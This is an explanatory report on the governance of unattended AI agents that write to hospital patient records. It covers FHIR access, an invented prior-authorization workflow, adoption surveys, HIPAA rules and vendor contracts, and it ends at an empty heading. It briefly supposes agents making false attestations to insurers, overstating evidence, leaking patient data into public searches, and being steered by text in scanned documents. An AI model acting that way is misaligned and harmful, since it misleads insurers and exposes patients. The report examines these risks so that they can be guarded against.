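# What hospitals need before they let unattended AI agents work on live patient records

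## What an unattended agent does in a hospital's records

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by repeatedly calling software tools and acting on the results. Hospitals in the United States have begun to connect such agents to patient records, and most still require a person to approve each step that has consequences. An unattended agent acts without that approval. Before running one, a hospital has to decide which records the agent may read, what it may change, and who will notice its mistakes.

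### The record and the ways into it

An electronic health record (EHR) is a hospital's system of record for patient data, orders and notes. The US government's page *Electronic Health Records and Their Benefits* lists diagnoses, medications, allergies, progress notes, test results, radiology images, and insurance and billing information among the usual contents. Nearly all of this is protected health information (PHI), the identifiable patient information that the US privacy law HIPAA covers. When a physician enters an order in the EHR, the pharmacy, laboratory or imaging department acts on it, so a wrong entry can quickly lead to the wrong care.

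Staff use the EHR through screens. Other software uses interfaces, chiefly FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the standard format and interface for reading and writing health records. FHIR divides a record into units called resources. Each patient, prescription, test result or note is one resource with its own web address. A program reads a resource by sending a GET request to its address. A GET request with search terms can return, for example, every prescription for patient 347. A POST request creates a new resource, and a PUT request replaces an existing one. The server can refuse a write. In an example from HL7, the standards organization that publishes FHIR, the server rejects a new patient because the medical record number already belongs to somebody else. Such a rule stops entries that conflict with existing data, but it would not stop a well-formed order for the wrong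 patient.

Most American EHRs have a standard FHIR interface because the federal government gives health systems a financial incentive to use certified EHRs, and one of the certifications requires the interface, according to MITRE's *ONC Certification Program*. That certification mainly covers getting data out of the EHR. A program's ability to write data depends much more on the vendor and the hospital.

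According to *Developer Resources* from Epic, a large EHR vendor, every customer runs its own copy of the system and decides which apps may connect to it. A developer registers an app and receives a client ID, which the hospital's system uses to determine what data the app may access. Epic distinguishes apps for patients, apps for clinicians and other staff, and backend systems; an agent that runs with nobody logged in would ordinarily connect as a backend system. *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Epic also launched a feature that lets its own agents look up information and perform tasks in other companies' applications.

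Production data are the live records that staff use in care, but developers mostly build software against other data. Epic allows only sample or synthetic data in its public test system, and an app has separate client IDs for testing and production. The environments also differ in small ways that can break software. The code that marks a number as a medical record number varies between Epic customers, and hospital staff have to map some fields before an outside interface can write to them. An agent that files data correctly in the test system may therefore find no matching field in the hospital's live system.

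Research environments are even further from live records. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a set of tests for medical agents, runs each task on an isolated server that holds the relevant patient's record. The agent can create medication orders, referrals and messages there, but no pharmacist or patient receives them. MedAgentBench, an earlier set of 300 tasks, does not carry out writes. According to *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), its software checks only that the agent's POST request is in a readable format, then reports success without sending anything to the record server. An agent can do well in such a setting without having to deal with the consequences of its entries, such as a duplicate order that it must find and cancel.

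### From drafting text to acting alone

*Agentic AI in Healthcare* (Roberts and Kowalczyk, 2026) describes an agent as working in a loop. It plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until it finishes the task, hands it to a person or stops. In a hospital, the model receives a goal and a list of tools, then writes a request to use one of them, such as a search for a patient's earlier scans. Ordinary software runs the search and returns the result as text, which the model uses to choose its next step. If the search finds nothing, the model may try another code or look through scanned letters from other clinics. The full sequence of steps, tool calls and results on one task is called the agent's trajectory. Because no programmer fixed that sequence beforehand, an agent is useful on untidy records, but it is also hard to predict what it will read or change.

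These systems vary widely in how much authority they have. At the cautious end, software only drafts text, such as a consultation note that the clinician reads and signs. Software with more authority prepares an action for a person to complete. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a chapter for leaders of academic medical centers, gives the example of an Epic tool that queries clinical data and fills in sets of orders for a clinician to approve. An agent that acts alone doesn't need this approval, and staff see its work afterwards, in a log or when an alert reports an exception. HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026) describes agents that are mostly near the cautious end, summarizing charts for pharmacists, nurses and case managers.

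The model may be the same at every point on this scale, while the permissions the hospital gives it differ. A vendor can often move a product from preparing to acting by changing its configuration, so an approval has to specify the actions it covers, not just name the product.

### Who approves, and what each person answers for

Each hospital decides which software may connect to its records, so it also decides whether to allow an unattended agent. The decision usually involves several people, whose responsibilities vary less from hospital to hospital than their titles and committees do.

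The compliance officer is responsible for making sure the hospital follows the law, its contracts with insurers and its own policies. If an agent sends statements to insurers, the officer needs to know that they are true and that the hospital can later show where each one came from. The hospital therefore needs an audit trail, a record that lets an investigator establish who or what took each action, when, and on what data. If an agent works under a nurse's login, the trail records its actions as the nurse's, so the hospital also needs attribution, which ties each recorded action to the verified identity of the agent or person that took it.

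The privacy officer is responsible for how the hospital uses and discloses PHI. For most purposes other than treatment, HIPAA's "minimum necessary" rule allows access only to the data a task needs, and an agent that can search a whole chart in seconds makes that rule harder to follow. The security chief worries about stolen credentials, leaks, and documents whose text could steer the model away from its task. The security chief can contain these risks with technical limits on what an agent can reach, change or send, which hold whatever the model outputs.

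The chief information officer has to keep the EHR running, and so is responsible for the agent's connection to it, the load the agent puts on it, and a workable routine for when the agent is down. A clinical lead, usually a senior physician or nurse in the service that uses the agent, is responsible for the patients. They must judge whether the agent reads a chart as a competent clinician would, and what happens to a patient whose treatment is delayed because it didn't.

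These duties can conflict. A clinical lead may want the agent to read every note, because the sentence an insurer needs could be anywhere in the chart, while the privacy officer would prefer that it open only a few of the hundreds of documents there. They have to decide together how much the agent may read, and the security chief then has to enforce that decision.

### One request, from the order to the insurer's decision

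Prior authorization is an insurer's approval that a hospital must get before it gives a treatment or before the insurer will pay for it. The work is repetitive, and much of it is still done by phone, fax and web portal. Clinicians and their staff spend hours on it each week, according to HL7's *Da Vinci Prior Authorization Support (PAS) FHIR IG*, a technical guide to automating the process.

In this invented example, a hospital's agent prepares and submits 400 of these requests a day. The patients and the insurer's criteria below are also invented. The case for leaving the agent unattended is that spending five minutes checking each request would take 33 hours of staff time a day, the full working time of about four people.

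One of the 400 begins when a physician orders an MRI for a patient with persistent back pain. The insurer covers the scan only if six weeks of physical therapy have not helped.

| Stage | What the agent does | Read or write |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Opens the new order and the patient's insurance details | Read, in the EHR |
| Requirement | Asks the insurer whether this scan needs authorization | Read, though the query may disclose patient data |
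| Criteria | Retrieves the insurer's rules and questionnaire | Read, from the insurer |
| Chart search | Looks through diagnoses, procedures, notes and earlier scans | Read, in the EHR |
| Preparation | Saves the completed questionnaire and its evidence | Write, in the EHR |
| Submission | Sends the request and supporting documents | Write, to the insurer |
| Tracking | Checks the status until a decision arrives | Read, from the insurer |
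| Supplement | Sends more documents if the insurer asks for them | Write, to the insurer |
| Result | Records the decision on the order | Write, in the EHR |
| Escalation | Puts a stalled, doubtful or denied case in a staff member's queue | Write, in the EHR |

The early stages of prior authorization are becoming routine. HL7 has companion guides for them, one for finding out what an insurer requires and another for downloading its questionnaire and gathering the answers. *Epic debuts instant prior authorization checks at 4 health systems* (Hughes, 2026) reported that clinicians at those systems could see inside the EHR whether UnitedHealthcare, Aetna or Network Health required authorization, and that 16 more insurers were testing the connection.

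The chart search is harder. A simple query will find the diagnosis, which is a coded entry, but the only evidence of the physical therapy is a scanned letter from an outside clinic that lists sessions over five weeks. A later note mentions that the patient kept up the exercises at home. Somebody has to judge whether that amounts to six weeks of therapy. An unattended agent either makes that judgment itself or recognizes that the evidence is unclear and escalates the case, and the insurer will see only the answer on the form.

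Some questionnaires also ask for an attestation, a clinician's own statement that the patient needs the service. An agent can copy such a statement from the chart. If it ticks the box without one, the hospital has told the insurer that a clinician vouches for the need when no clinician has considered it.

HL7's guide requires that the provider be able to review patient information before it is submitted, and to amend or withhold it, but the provider may turn this review off. With the review off, the invented hospital's agent submits requests unattended instead of only preparing them. An intermediary then translates each request, where necessary, into X12 278, the older message format that HIPAA prescribes, and the insurer's system replies automatically. The reply may be a final decision, but at present the insurer more often marks the request as "pended", meaning that a decision will follow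 later. HL7 attributes this largely to missing documentation, and reports that insurers at the forefront of automation think an immediate answer is possible in up to 80% of cases.

The agent then has to monitor its requests. A rule from CMS (2024), the federal agency that runs Medicare, requires many government-regulated plans to decide urgent requests within 72 hours and standard ones within seven days, and to give a specific reason for a denial. The rule does not cover drugs. The same plans must offer a FHIR-based interface for prior authorization from January 2027. *Prior authorization in the real world* (Hughes, 2026) described the industry's move away from its older methods as slow but sure, so the invented agent would probably still send some of its 400 requests through web portals, filling in forms much as an employee would.

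Each request involves at least three writes: the saved questionnaire, the submission and the recorded decision. That makes 1,200 writes a day, 400 of them to organizations outside the hospital. Staff can correct an entry in the chart and cancel or amend a request at the insurer, but they cannot undo the disclosure of the patient's data. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* therefore treats the delay between an action and its discovery as the variable that matters for safety, and regards a prior-authorization agent as a substantial risk even though it never touches the medication list. If one request in a hundred contains a false statement, the hospital sends four such requests a day. If the first warning is a denial on the seventh day, about 28 have already gone out, and any that were approved will not produce a denial to alert staff.

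## Why approval is withheld

Hospitals use AI widely, but few let it act on patient records without a person's approval. In an Eliciting Insights poll of executives at 120 US health systems, 75% used at least one AI application in 2026, up from 59% the year before, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*. That count includes software that only drafts text. At UCHealth in Colorado, a clinician must click "accept" before any order that AI has prepared takes effect. Richard Zane, its chief medical and innovation officer, attributes this limit to "regulation, liability, and culture" and thinks the models could already do more. The trade publication Becker's Hospital Review interviewed him for an article that Awesome Capital's *Kill switches, guardrails* (2026) reproduces.

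### How many hospitals run agents

The often-repeated figure that 3% of health systems have deployed agents comes from a survey by Microsoft, which sells agents, and The Health Management Academy, a membership organization for health-system executives. Microsoft's *Assessing healthcare's agentic AI readiness* reports that 43% of respondents were piloting or testing agentic AI, "yet only 3% have deployed agents in live workflows", and a third had no plans to explore it in the next year or two. Microsoft does not say how many senior executives at US provider organizations were surveyed and interviewed. The Health Management Academy's *The Readiness Gap* puts the share that had deployed agents at about 4%, which would be a difference of one respondent in a sample of 100.

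The results appeared in the journal NEJM AI around the turn of the year, so the answers date from 2025 at the latest. Later writers have changed the wording. In *Four Digital Transformation Lessons for Healthcare Agentic AI*, McHugh and Higley (2026) wrote in August that 3% of leaders "are actively deploying" agents, as if the number were current. The news site AlgeriaTech changed "live workflows" to the narrower "live clinical agents". The original wording would also cover an agent that closes IT tickets, or one whose every action a nurse approves. The 3% is therefore an old figure for agents of any kind, and the share of hospitals with unattended agents in patient records was presumably smaller.

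Other surveys give very different numbers because they asked different questions. The consultancy Deloitte found that 61% of leaders were already building agents or implementing initiatives, according to Constellation Research's *Healthcare value chain eyes agentic AI efficiencies*. But half of the 100 respondents worked for health insurers, and a hospital can spend a long time building an agent before it runs one. KLAS, which researches health software, heard from more than 3,000 respondents in 2025. Only 17 mentioned agentic AI, and one organization reported using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Where healthcare is really using AI in 2025*.

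No survey gives a good count for late 2026, but individual cases show where agents have got to. Most of them answer the phone or handle appointments:

- Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reported in December that the institute was extending a voice agent to all eight of its locations. In a pilot, the agent had cut the share of calls that went directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds.
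- At MUSC Health in South Carolina, patients can get prescription refills through a voice agent that works inside the Epic EHR in real time, as HIT Consultant (2026) reported.
- WellSpan Health's agent handles more than 140,000 patient calls a month with no clinician on the line, according to AHA's *Avoiding Missteps*, an article from the American Hospital Association. Staff review every interaction before WellSpan gives the agent more autonomy.

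MUSC also has the closest real counterpart to the invented agent with 400 daily requests. *Healthcare AI agents, explained*, from Becker's Hospital Review, describes MUSC's use of agents from the company Notable, and AlgeriaTech reports that they complete 40% of its prior authorizations without staff. If that is right, at least one large health system has already approved what most others refuse. But the completion rate doesn't show how many of the completed requests were accurate, which a compliance officer would also want to know.

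### The Epic agents at Advocate and ECU

In March 2026 Epic announced Agent Factory, a drag-and-drop platform that lets health systems build their own agents inside the EHR. Phil Lindemann, an Epic vice president, said new tools sometimes go from concept to deployment in days or weeks, according to MedCity News' *Epic Is Letting Health Systems Build Their Own Agents*. The best-known early users are Advocate Health and ECU Health, a system of nine hospitals in North Carolina. The table draws on accounts from HLTH and from Epic's *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory* (2026).

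| Agent | What it produces | What staff still do | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate, inpatient pharmacy | A summary of history, medications and progress notes | A pharmacist verifies the medication order | No figure |
| Advocate, infusion | Prepared charts, parts of the scheduling and messages to patients | HLTH and Epic mention no approval step | No figure |
| ECU, transfer center | A summary of the patient's chart | Nurses handle the transfer | 20 hours saved a week and no hallucinations, according to HLTH |
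| ECU, discharge planning | A summary of the patient's stay | Case managers and clinicians plan the discharge | 20 hours saved a week, according to Epic |

HLTH and Epic both call Advocate's agents autonomous. The pharmacy agent may well run without anyone starting it, but its summary has no effect until a pharmacist reads it and decides on the order. The infusion agents come closer to acting alone, since their messages and appointments go directly to patients.

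The published results are hard to use because the sources disagree. HLTH and the staffing firm Healthcare IT Leaders' *Epic UGM 2026* attribute the 20 hours saved each week to the transfer center, while Epic attributes them to the discharge summaries. The saving is a little over two hours a week at each of the nine hospitals if Epic is right, but half a nurse's working week if it all comes from one transfer center. Sources also disagree on whether Advocate's agents are running. Epic described Advocate as "live" with them in July, while the news site Forkast describes it as preparing to launch them.

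The report of no hallucinations (invented statements) calls for even more caution. HLTH does not say who checked for them or how many summaries they compared with the charts. Someone who sees only the summary can easily miss such errors. Rob Allen, chief executive of Intermountain Health, told the AHA that a summarization tool there turned a nurse's note about housekeeping preparing a room into a statement that the care team had "cleaned the patient".

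### Objections that engineering can answer

Many hospitals could not reconstruct what an agent did. Black Book Research, a market-research firm, surveyed 182 US hospital leaders for *U.S. Hospitals Underfund AI Governance as Adoption Accelerates* (2025). Only 22% had high confidence that they could give regulators or insurers a complete, auditable explanation of their AI within 30 days. High confidence meant a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and 44% chose 1 or 2 (Pennic, 2025).

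Advisory Board's *More hospitals are adopting AI. But do they have a governance strategy?* (2025) reports that the survey ran from October 15 to November 8, 2025, so some hospitals may have improved since. The survey covered AI in general, and it recorded how confident leaders felt about producing the explanation without testing whether they could. Hospitals are probably less able to explain an agent's actions than the survey suggests. A hospital can explain a risk score with the model's inputs and output, but to explain why the hypothetical agent told an insurer that a patient had completed six weeks of physical therapy, it needs the full record of the agent's steps, including the scanned letter and the later note that the agent relied on. If the hospital spent its 30 days explaining that one request, the agent would send another 12,000 in the meantime, at 400 a day.

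For this reason, Hoag Health System in California has not deployed any agents. Kathy Azeez-Narain, its chief digital and customer innovation officer, told Becker's she would be skeptical of any leader who claimed full deployment, because the infrastructure for overseeing agents "doesn't broadly exist yet". Hoag is building audit trails and a legal and compliance framework first. Most hospitals are spending little on this work. In the Black Book survey, the median hospital planned to put 4.2% of its combined 2026 IT and quality budget into AI governance and safety. Software can record an agent's steps, so a hospital willing to pay can meet this objection without waiting for a new law.

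Leaders also worry that agents will have too much access. Lee Schwamm, chief digital health officer of Yale New Haven Health, told Becker's that agents might violate role-based access controls, which limit what each user can see and do according to their job. *Healthcare's agentic AI boom is outpacing governance* (Hughes, 2026) covered a September report from Imprivata, whose chief medical and growth officer warned that agents without proper guardrails could put patient safety at risk. Imprivata has a commercial interest in that warning because it sells access management to hospitals and had introduced a product in March for controlling the identities and access of AI agents (Imprivata, 2026).

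Semperis, another security company, found that only 27% of healthcare respondents were confident they could fully recover if an agent exposed administrator credentials, according to TechTarget's *Healthcare embraces AI while facing an identity security gap*. Both companies profit from fear of such exposures, but Schwamm, who buys security products, describes much the same problem.

A hospital can restrict an agent to reading records. According to MarketScale's *OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare is getting wired into Epic*, OpenAI's connection between ChatGPT for Healthcare and Epic's EHR is read-only, and UCSF Health is piloting it. Such a tool cannot enter a wrong order, but it can still open more of a chart than its task needs. None of the five leaders in *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026), including Cedars-Sinai chief information officer Craig Kwiatkowski,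 trusted even this limited version unconditionally.

Access will get harder to manage when agents from different companies work together. Epic plans to let outside agents connect to its software in 2027, and its own agents connect outward. *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* (Deans, 2026) describes a debate over which tasks outside software will be able to perform, who controls its access, and who pays as traffic grows.

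The fear that nobody could stop an agent has less direct support. No leader in the Becker's interviews reported that staff had failed to shut off an agent. Zane lists an "immediate kill switch" among UCHealth's safeguards, along with full audit logs, strict permissions and no access to ordering. Knowing when to use the switch may be the harder problem for many hospitals. The Health Management Academy found that hospitals traditionally govern technology through periodic reviews, whereas agents need continuous monitoring. If the invented hospital reviewed its agent once a quarter, a working switch would do little to stop false requests between reviews.

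Some hospitals also have basic preparation to do, such as documenting their workflows. AONL's *Workflow disruption biggest barrier to AI adoption, survey finds* reports that 59% of respondents to a late-2025 McKinsey survey named workflow disruption as the top concern about AI. In *Trust Falls and Agentic Calls*, the consultant Rai Basharat recalls asking a group of healthcare leaders at HIMSS, the large health-technology conference, whether they could show a documented process for how a claim moves from submission to payment. Most of them laughed. If experienced staff know the steps of prior authorization but nobody has written them down, a hospital cannot give those steps to an agent or check whether it followed them.

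### Objections that need law or contract

An audit trail can prove that an agent sent a false statement, but it cannot settle who is liable for the consequences. Basharat's group at HIMSS surveyed 21 participants on who should bear primary legal liability if an autonomous clinical AI made a harmful error. Fourteen wanted an entirely new model of shared liability, three chose the software vendor, three the attending physician, and one the health system.

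In the Becker's interviews, Azeez-Narain gave the simpler answer that the physician "owns that outcome" whenever software touches anything that influences a care decision. That rule is reasonable if a physician has approved the action, but applied to the invented agent, it would make a physician answer for a form they had never seen. Schwamm considers "immature liability frameworks" and the risk of harm from unanticipated actions major barriers to agents that deliver care to patients.

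Hospitals have reason to expect that they will be held liable for harm an agent causes. In *Clinical AI's Liability Question Is Really an Access Question*, Balonis (2026) argues that the American Medical Association's framework for AI shifts liability toward health systems, which makes logs of who accessed which data essential to a legal defense. Balonis is the security chief at Kiteworks, a data-security vendor, so this conclusion suits the company. The argument is also incomplete, because logs that help a hospital show it acted carefully could equally prove that its agent caused the harm.

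A contract can move some of the financial risk to the vendor. Basharat describes a shift toward pricing by outcome, in which the vendor earns more if, for example, insurers accept a larger share of claims without correction. This gives the vendor a reason to care whether the agent works. But if the vendor earns money from each prior authorization approved, it could also gain when its agent overstates the evidence. The vendor's fee may be much smaller than the loss from one delayed cancer treatment. To cover a loss of that size, the hospital would need an indemnity, a promise by the vendor to pay for specified harms. Even then, an injured patient could sue the hospital, because the patient never signed the contract.

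Contracts also matter when a hospital cannot check a vendor's claims. In a review published by OpenAI, clinicians rated ChatGPT for Healthcare's answers safe in 99.1% of 4,363 ratings, which leaves about 39 ratings that were not "safe". MarketScale recommends that each hospital repeat the validation with its own note templates, medication workflows and mix of specialties. The result also concerns answers that a clinician reads, so it gives little information about what would happen if software acted on them.

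Many hospitals are poorly equipped to do their own validation. The health system UPMC and KLAS surveyed more than two dozen health-system leaders and found significant gaps in validation, testing environments and the measurement of success (UPMC Enterprises, *Validation and Trust*, 2026). The amount of software hospitals have to assess is also growing. *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features* (Diaz, 2026) describes a health system in Savannah, Georgia, that chose to introduce Epic's AI features gradually, with clinical oversight.

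A hospital may need a contract with the vendor before it can properly use a test environment. The contract could give the hospital the agent's full logs, require notice before the vendor changes the model, and allow the hospital to share its results with others. Omkar Kulkarni of Children's Hospital Los Angeles, who leads a consortium of more than 25 pediatric health systems, told Becker's that hospitals should share data on agents' performance and accuracy where appropriate. If they did, a small hospital would not have to rely on the vendor's figures or repeat every test itself.

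Hospitals also have some bargaining power. CommonSpirit Health, a system of 150 hospitals, dropped a vendor whose software drafts notes from conversations with patients. The vendor could not meet CommonSpirit's requirements on the use of patient data when they renegotiated the contract, chief information officer Daniel Barchi told the AHA. The committee that made the decision has rejected 17 proposed uses of AI so far. A small community hospital might find it harder to drop a product, particularly one from its EHR vendor.

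### What refusal costs

Refusing an agent also does harm, because someone still has to do the work. Becker's Hospital Review's *New CIO report* draws on a survey and interviews with more than 60 health-system technology leaders. Of those surveyed, 94% thought that delays in adopting AI would put their organization at a competitive disadvantage, and 77% expected to miss out on meaningful savings if they delayed even one or two years. In *Beyond the Pilot* (2026), a white paper from Qventus, which sells AI to hospitals, 65% of respondents rated the pressure to put AI into operation at 7 or more out of 10. These figures show that leaders feel pressure to adopt AI, but they are weak evidence that any particular agent would help patients.

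The burden is easier to measure for prior authorization. Basharat cites a 2025 American Medical Association survey in which clinicians completed about 39 requests a week in about 13 hours, or 20 minutes each. At that rate, the hypothetical hospital's 400 daily requests would take 133 hours by hand. If staff only checked what the agent had prepared, the work would fall to 33 hours. The hospital could therefore keep its approval step and still get most of the saving from the agent's preparation.

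That calculation favors the agent, since it assumes that nobody has to redo its work. Epic reported a much smaller gain from its assistant for appealing insurers' denials, with staff creating appeals over medical necessity 23% faster, according to Healthcare IT Leaders. Still, a hospital that wants to save labor can get much of the benefit without running an agent unattended. Speed is a better argument for removing approval, because a patient whose request is ready on Friday evening may have to wait until Monday for someone to check it.

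Staff make mistakes too, so an agent's error rate means little unless it is compared with theirs. Suppose that employees at the invented hospital put a false statement in two requests out of a hundred, and the agent in one. If the hospital refused the agent, it would send eight false requests a day instead of four. Barchi argues more broadly that healthcare is full of risk and that leaders should not treat AI as uniquely dangerous. His example is CommonSpirit's AI dashboard, which tracks 260 active tools and displays next to them the figure 120, the number of people who died in North American hospital parking lots and garages in the previous year.

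The comparison is limited because different employees tend to make different mistakes, whereas an agent that misreads one clinic's letters may misread all of them in the same way. Someone looking only at the average error rate would not see that every patient from that clinic had a false statement on their form.

Withholding approval does not keep AI out of a hospital. Basharat cites a December 2025 Wolters Kluwer survey of 518 healthcare workers, in which 40% had come across unauthorized AI tools at work and nearly 20% had used them. A third of those users said their organization had no approved tool that did what they needed. A refusal meant to protect patient data can therefore expose it, because the hospital has no record when an employee pastes a chart into a personal chatbot account.

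Some leaders are more ready for agents than the cautious interviews suggest. Basharat asked the HIMSS group whether they would trust an agent to schedule their own mother's surgery, and then whether they would trust it to approve her prior authorization. Most people raised their hands for the first question, and most of those kept them up for the second. Of the 21 people in the survey, eight were "excited and ready for implementation", 12 were cautiously optimistic but wanted more proof, and one was highly skeptical. The audience was small and had chosen to attend a session about agents, and the host works for a company that sells AI consulting. Insurers approve prior authorizations, so the answers to the second question do not directly cover an agent that submits requests for a hospital.

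Everyone in the same group agreed that a licensed person must stay involved in diagnosis, treatment planning and medication management. When Basharat asked them for the biggest barrier to trust, 57% named hallucinations and clinical inaccuracy, and only 14% named privacy and security. The group was evidently less sure than Zane that the models are good enough.

According to Schwamm, Yale New Haven's policy requires a person's involvement in every tool that supports clinical decisions or diagnosis. In operations and administration, people first check a model's results extensively, and if it exceeds its benchmarks, the policy lets it run on its own with periodic audits. Prior authorization has elements of both categories, because it is paperwork for an insurer, but deciding whether a patient has had enough physical therapy is a clinical judgment.

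## What the rules require of an agent that touches patient data

HIPAA does not prohibit hospitals from running unattended agents, and no federal rule lists what such an agent may do. Hospitals must instead meet general duties, most of which predate the technology, whether a nurse or a program does the work. Some of these duties are easy to apply to software, but others were written for people who can be trained, questioned or disciplined.

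### The Security Rule's technical safeguards

HIPAA's Security Rule binds "covered entities", which include hospitals and insurers, and their "business associates", the companies that handle protected health information (PHI) for them. Its technical safeguards, which take up about a page, were issued in 2003 and last amended in 2013, according to eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*. Some specifications are "required", while the hospital must adopt "addressable" ones if they are reasonable and appropriate. If they are not, it must document why and use an equivalent measure where one is reasonable.

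HIPAA's access control standard requires a hospital to give access "only to those persons or software programs that have been granted access rights". A program can therefore hold access rights, and the hospital has to decide what they are before the agent connects. The standard lets the hospital choose the method. HHS, the federal health department, first proposed provisions for access by context, role or user. According to the official commentary in Bricker's *HIPAA Security Regulations*, the final rule required unique user identification and an emergency access procedure. Many hospitals meet the emergency requirement with a "break the glass" button that opens a restricted chart and records the reason, but nothing requires them to give an agent that button.

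Automatic logoff, an addressable specification, protects a screen that a nurse has walked away from. An agent working through 400 requests may never go idle, so short-lived credentials would serve the purpose better. The hospital should document that substitution.

HIPAA requires hospitals to "assign a unique name and/or number for identifying and tracking user identity". It defines a user as a person or entity with authorized access, and whether a program counts as an entity is unclear. The safer reading is that an unattended agent needs its own ID. Military Health System's *Access Controls* (2022) describes the identifier as linking a user to actions taken "by or on behalf of that user", so a vendor could argue that an agent acting for a nurse may use the nurse's ID. That argument is weak when the nurse neither starts the action nor sees it.

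The rule on **audit controls** requires the hospital to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity in information systems" that contain or use PHI. The agent's own software is such a system, because the trajectory of each request includes text from the patient's chart. An EHR access log leaves out the trajectory, so it is probably not enough on its own. The rule does not specify what a log must contain or how often staff must examine it. With 1,200 writes a day, staff could realistically examine only a sample.

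**Integrity.** Hospitals must protect PHI from "improper alteration or destruction". The usual tools, such as checksums and digital signatures, detect unauthorized changes but not false entries by an agent that has permission to write. A hospital could use all of them and still have a form in the chart that claims six weeks of therapy when the letter lists five. It is unclear whether HHS would treat that as improper alteration.

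**Authentication.** The hospital must verify that whoever seeks access "is the one claimed". An employee proves this with a password and perhaps a code sent to a phone. A backend system typically signs its requests with a private cryptographic key. The signature proves only that the holder of the key sent the request, not that the model using the key is the version the hospital tested or that it is still following the hospital's instructions rather than text in a scanned document.

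The rule's **transmission security** standard requires protection against unauthorized access to data in transit. Encryption is addressable, though a hospital would struggle to justify sending charts over the internet without it. An agent's data travel further than an employee's, from the EHR to the agent's software, then to the company that runs the model, and then to the insurer. Encryption can protect every link, but it won't stop the agent from sending a file to the wrong insurer.

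### The Security Rule update has stalled

HHS proposed a stricter Security Rule in January 2025. The proposal would make nearly all addressable specifications mandatory, require multi-factor authentication and an inventory of technology assets, and require business associates to verify their safeguards in writing every year. HHS also wrote in its commentary that hospitals should include AI tools in their risk analyses.

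None of this is in force. The government's 2026 regulatory agenda moved the projected final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified it as a "long-term action", according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine cautions in *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) that such dates are "not set in stone". Another firm, Alston & Bird, thinks the proposal may still go ahead in some form (*HHS Office for Civil Rights Delays Final HIPAA Security Rule Until 2027*, 2026).

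A hospital deciding today should apply the 2003 text. It already has to analyze the risks to its electronic PHI, and connecting an agent is a large enough change to require a new analysis. If the vendor contract will run past 2027, the hospital could include the proposed requirements now, since most of them are sensible for an agent anyway.

### How much of the chart the agent may read

The minimum-necessary rule, in section 164.502 of the regulations, requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to limit the patient information they use, disclose or request to what they need for the purpose. Its treatment exception covers disclosures to healthcare providers for treatment, and requests by them, but does not mention a hospital's internal use of its own records. Even for staff who treat patients, the hospital has to identify which roles need which kinds of information.

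The invented agent could not rely on the exception anyway, because HIPAA classes prior authorization as a payment activity. The hospital therefore has to limit what the agent sends and what it reads. Sending is easier to limit. An insurer is also a covered entity, so the hospital may treat the insurer's request as the minimum necessary when that is reasonable. If the questionnaire asks for evidence of physical therapy, the agent can send the clinic's letter, but it should not attach three years of notes in case they help.

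Reading is harder to limit. HIPAA's definition of "use" includes examination and analysis, so a search by software counts even if no person sees the results. A hospital is also not allowed to use an entire medical record unless it can specifically justify needing all of it. An employee looking for the therapy letter would probably skim the titles and open a few likely documents, but an agent can open everything, and each document it reads may go to an outside model. A hospital could argue for almost every request that the agent must read the whole chart because the evidence could be anywhere. Letting the agent start with documents from the relevant clinic and dates, and widen the search only if it finds nothing, is easier to defend.

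These rules may change sooner than the Security Rule. Inside Privacy's *OMB Publishes 2026 Unified Agenda Signaling Upcoming Health Privacy and Interoperability Updates* (2026) lists a final Privacy Rule on coordinated care among HHS's plans for the year, and Alston & Bird expected it in August. The 2021 proposal included a new exception to the minimum-necessary standard for coordinating an individual patient's care. The privacy officer should check the current text before approving an agent for care coordination.

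### The contract with the model vendor

A company becomes a business associate when it creates, receives, maintains or transmits PHI on a hospital's behalf. A vendor that runs the model for a hospital's agent receives PHI in every prompt that contains chart text. If the vendor promises to delete each prompt immediately, the risk is lower, but the vendor has still received the data. The hospital therefore needs a business associate agreement before the agent sends the vendor any PHI.

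The agreement must specify how the vendor may use the PHI and require the vendor to follow the Security Rule, report breaches, and return or destroy the data when the contract ends, if feasible. The vendor must bind its subcontractors to the same restrictions. With an agent, one company may sell the product, another run the model, and a third host the logs. The insurer doesn't need such an agreement with the hospital, because it receives the request for its own purposes as a covered entity.

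An agent's tools can break this chain. An agent that doesn't recognize an abbreviation in the therapy letter might paste the sentence, with the patient's name, into a public web search. The search company has no agreement with the hospital, so this would probably be an impermissible disclosure. The hospital can train employees not to make this mistake, but with an agent it has to block the tool or remove identifying details from the query.

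Training on patient data also needs an explicit clause. A business associate may use PHI only as the agreement and the law allow, with a limited exception for its own management and administration. It is doubtful that this exception covers improving a general-purpose model. If the agreement lets the vendor de-identify the data first, the vendor could use it much more broadly, and a hospital may accept such a clause without noticing it.

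### How long to keep the logs

Section 164.316 requires hospitals to keep certain security documentation for six years, including their policies and written records of any action or assessment that the Security Rule requires them to document. It does not name raw audit logs. The rule separately requires regular review of system activity, so a hospital should keep its record of each review for six years, but it can argue that it may delete the underlying logs sooner.

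A hospital would be unwise to delete an unattended agent's trajectories after 90 days. HHS can seek civil penalties for up to six years after a violation, and without the trajectory, the hospital could prove that somebody reviewed the logs but could not explain what the agent did. However, keeping trajectories for six years would create a second large store of PHI, which the hospital would have to protect as carefully as the EHR. At 400 requests a day, that store would cover 876,000 requests, many with copies of chart text.

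State laws on medical records and a hospital's contracts with insurers may require longer retention periods. The hospital should set the retention period before the agent starts, because a vendor's default may be only a few weeks.

### When an agent's mistake is a breach

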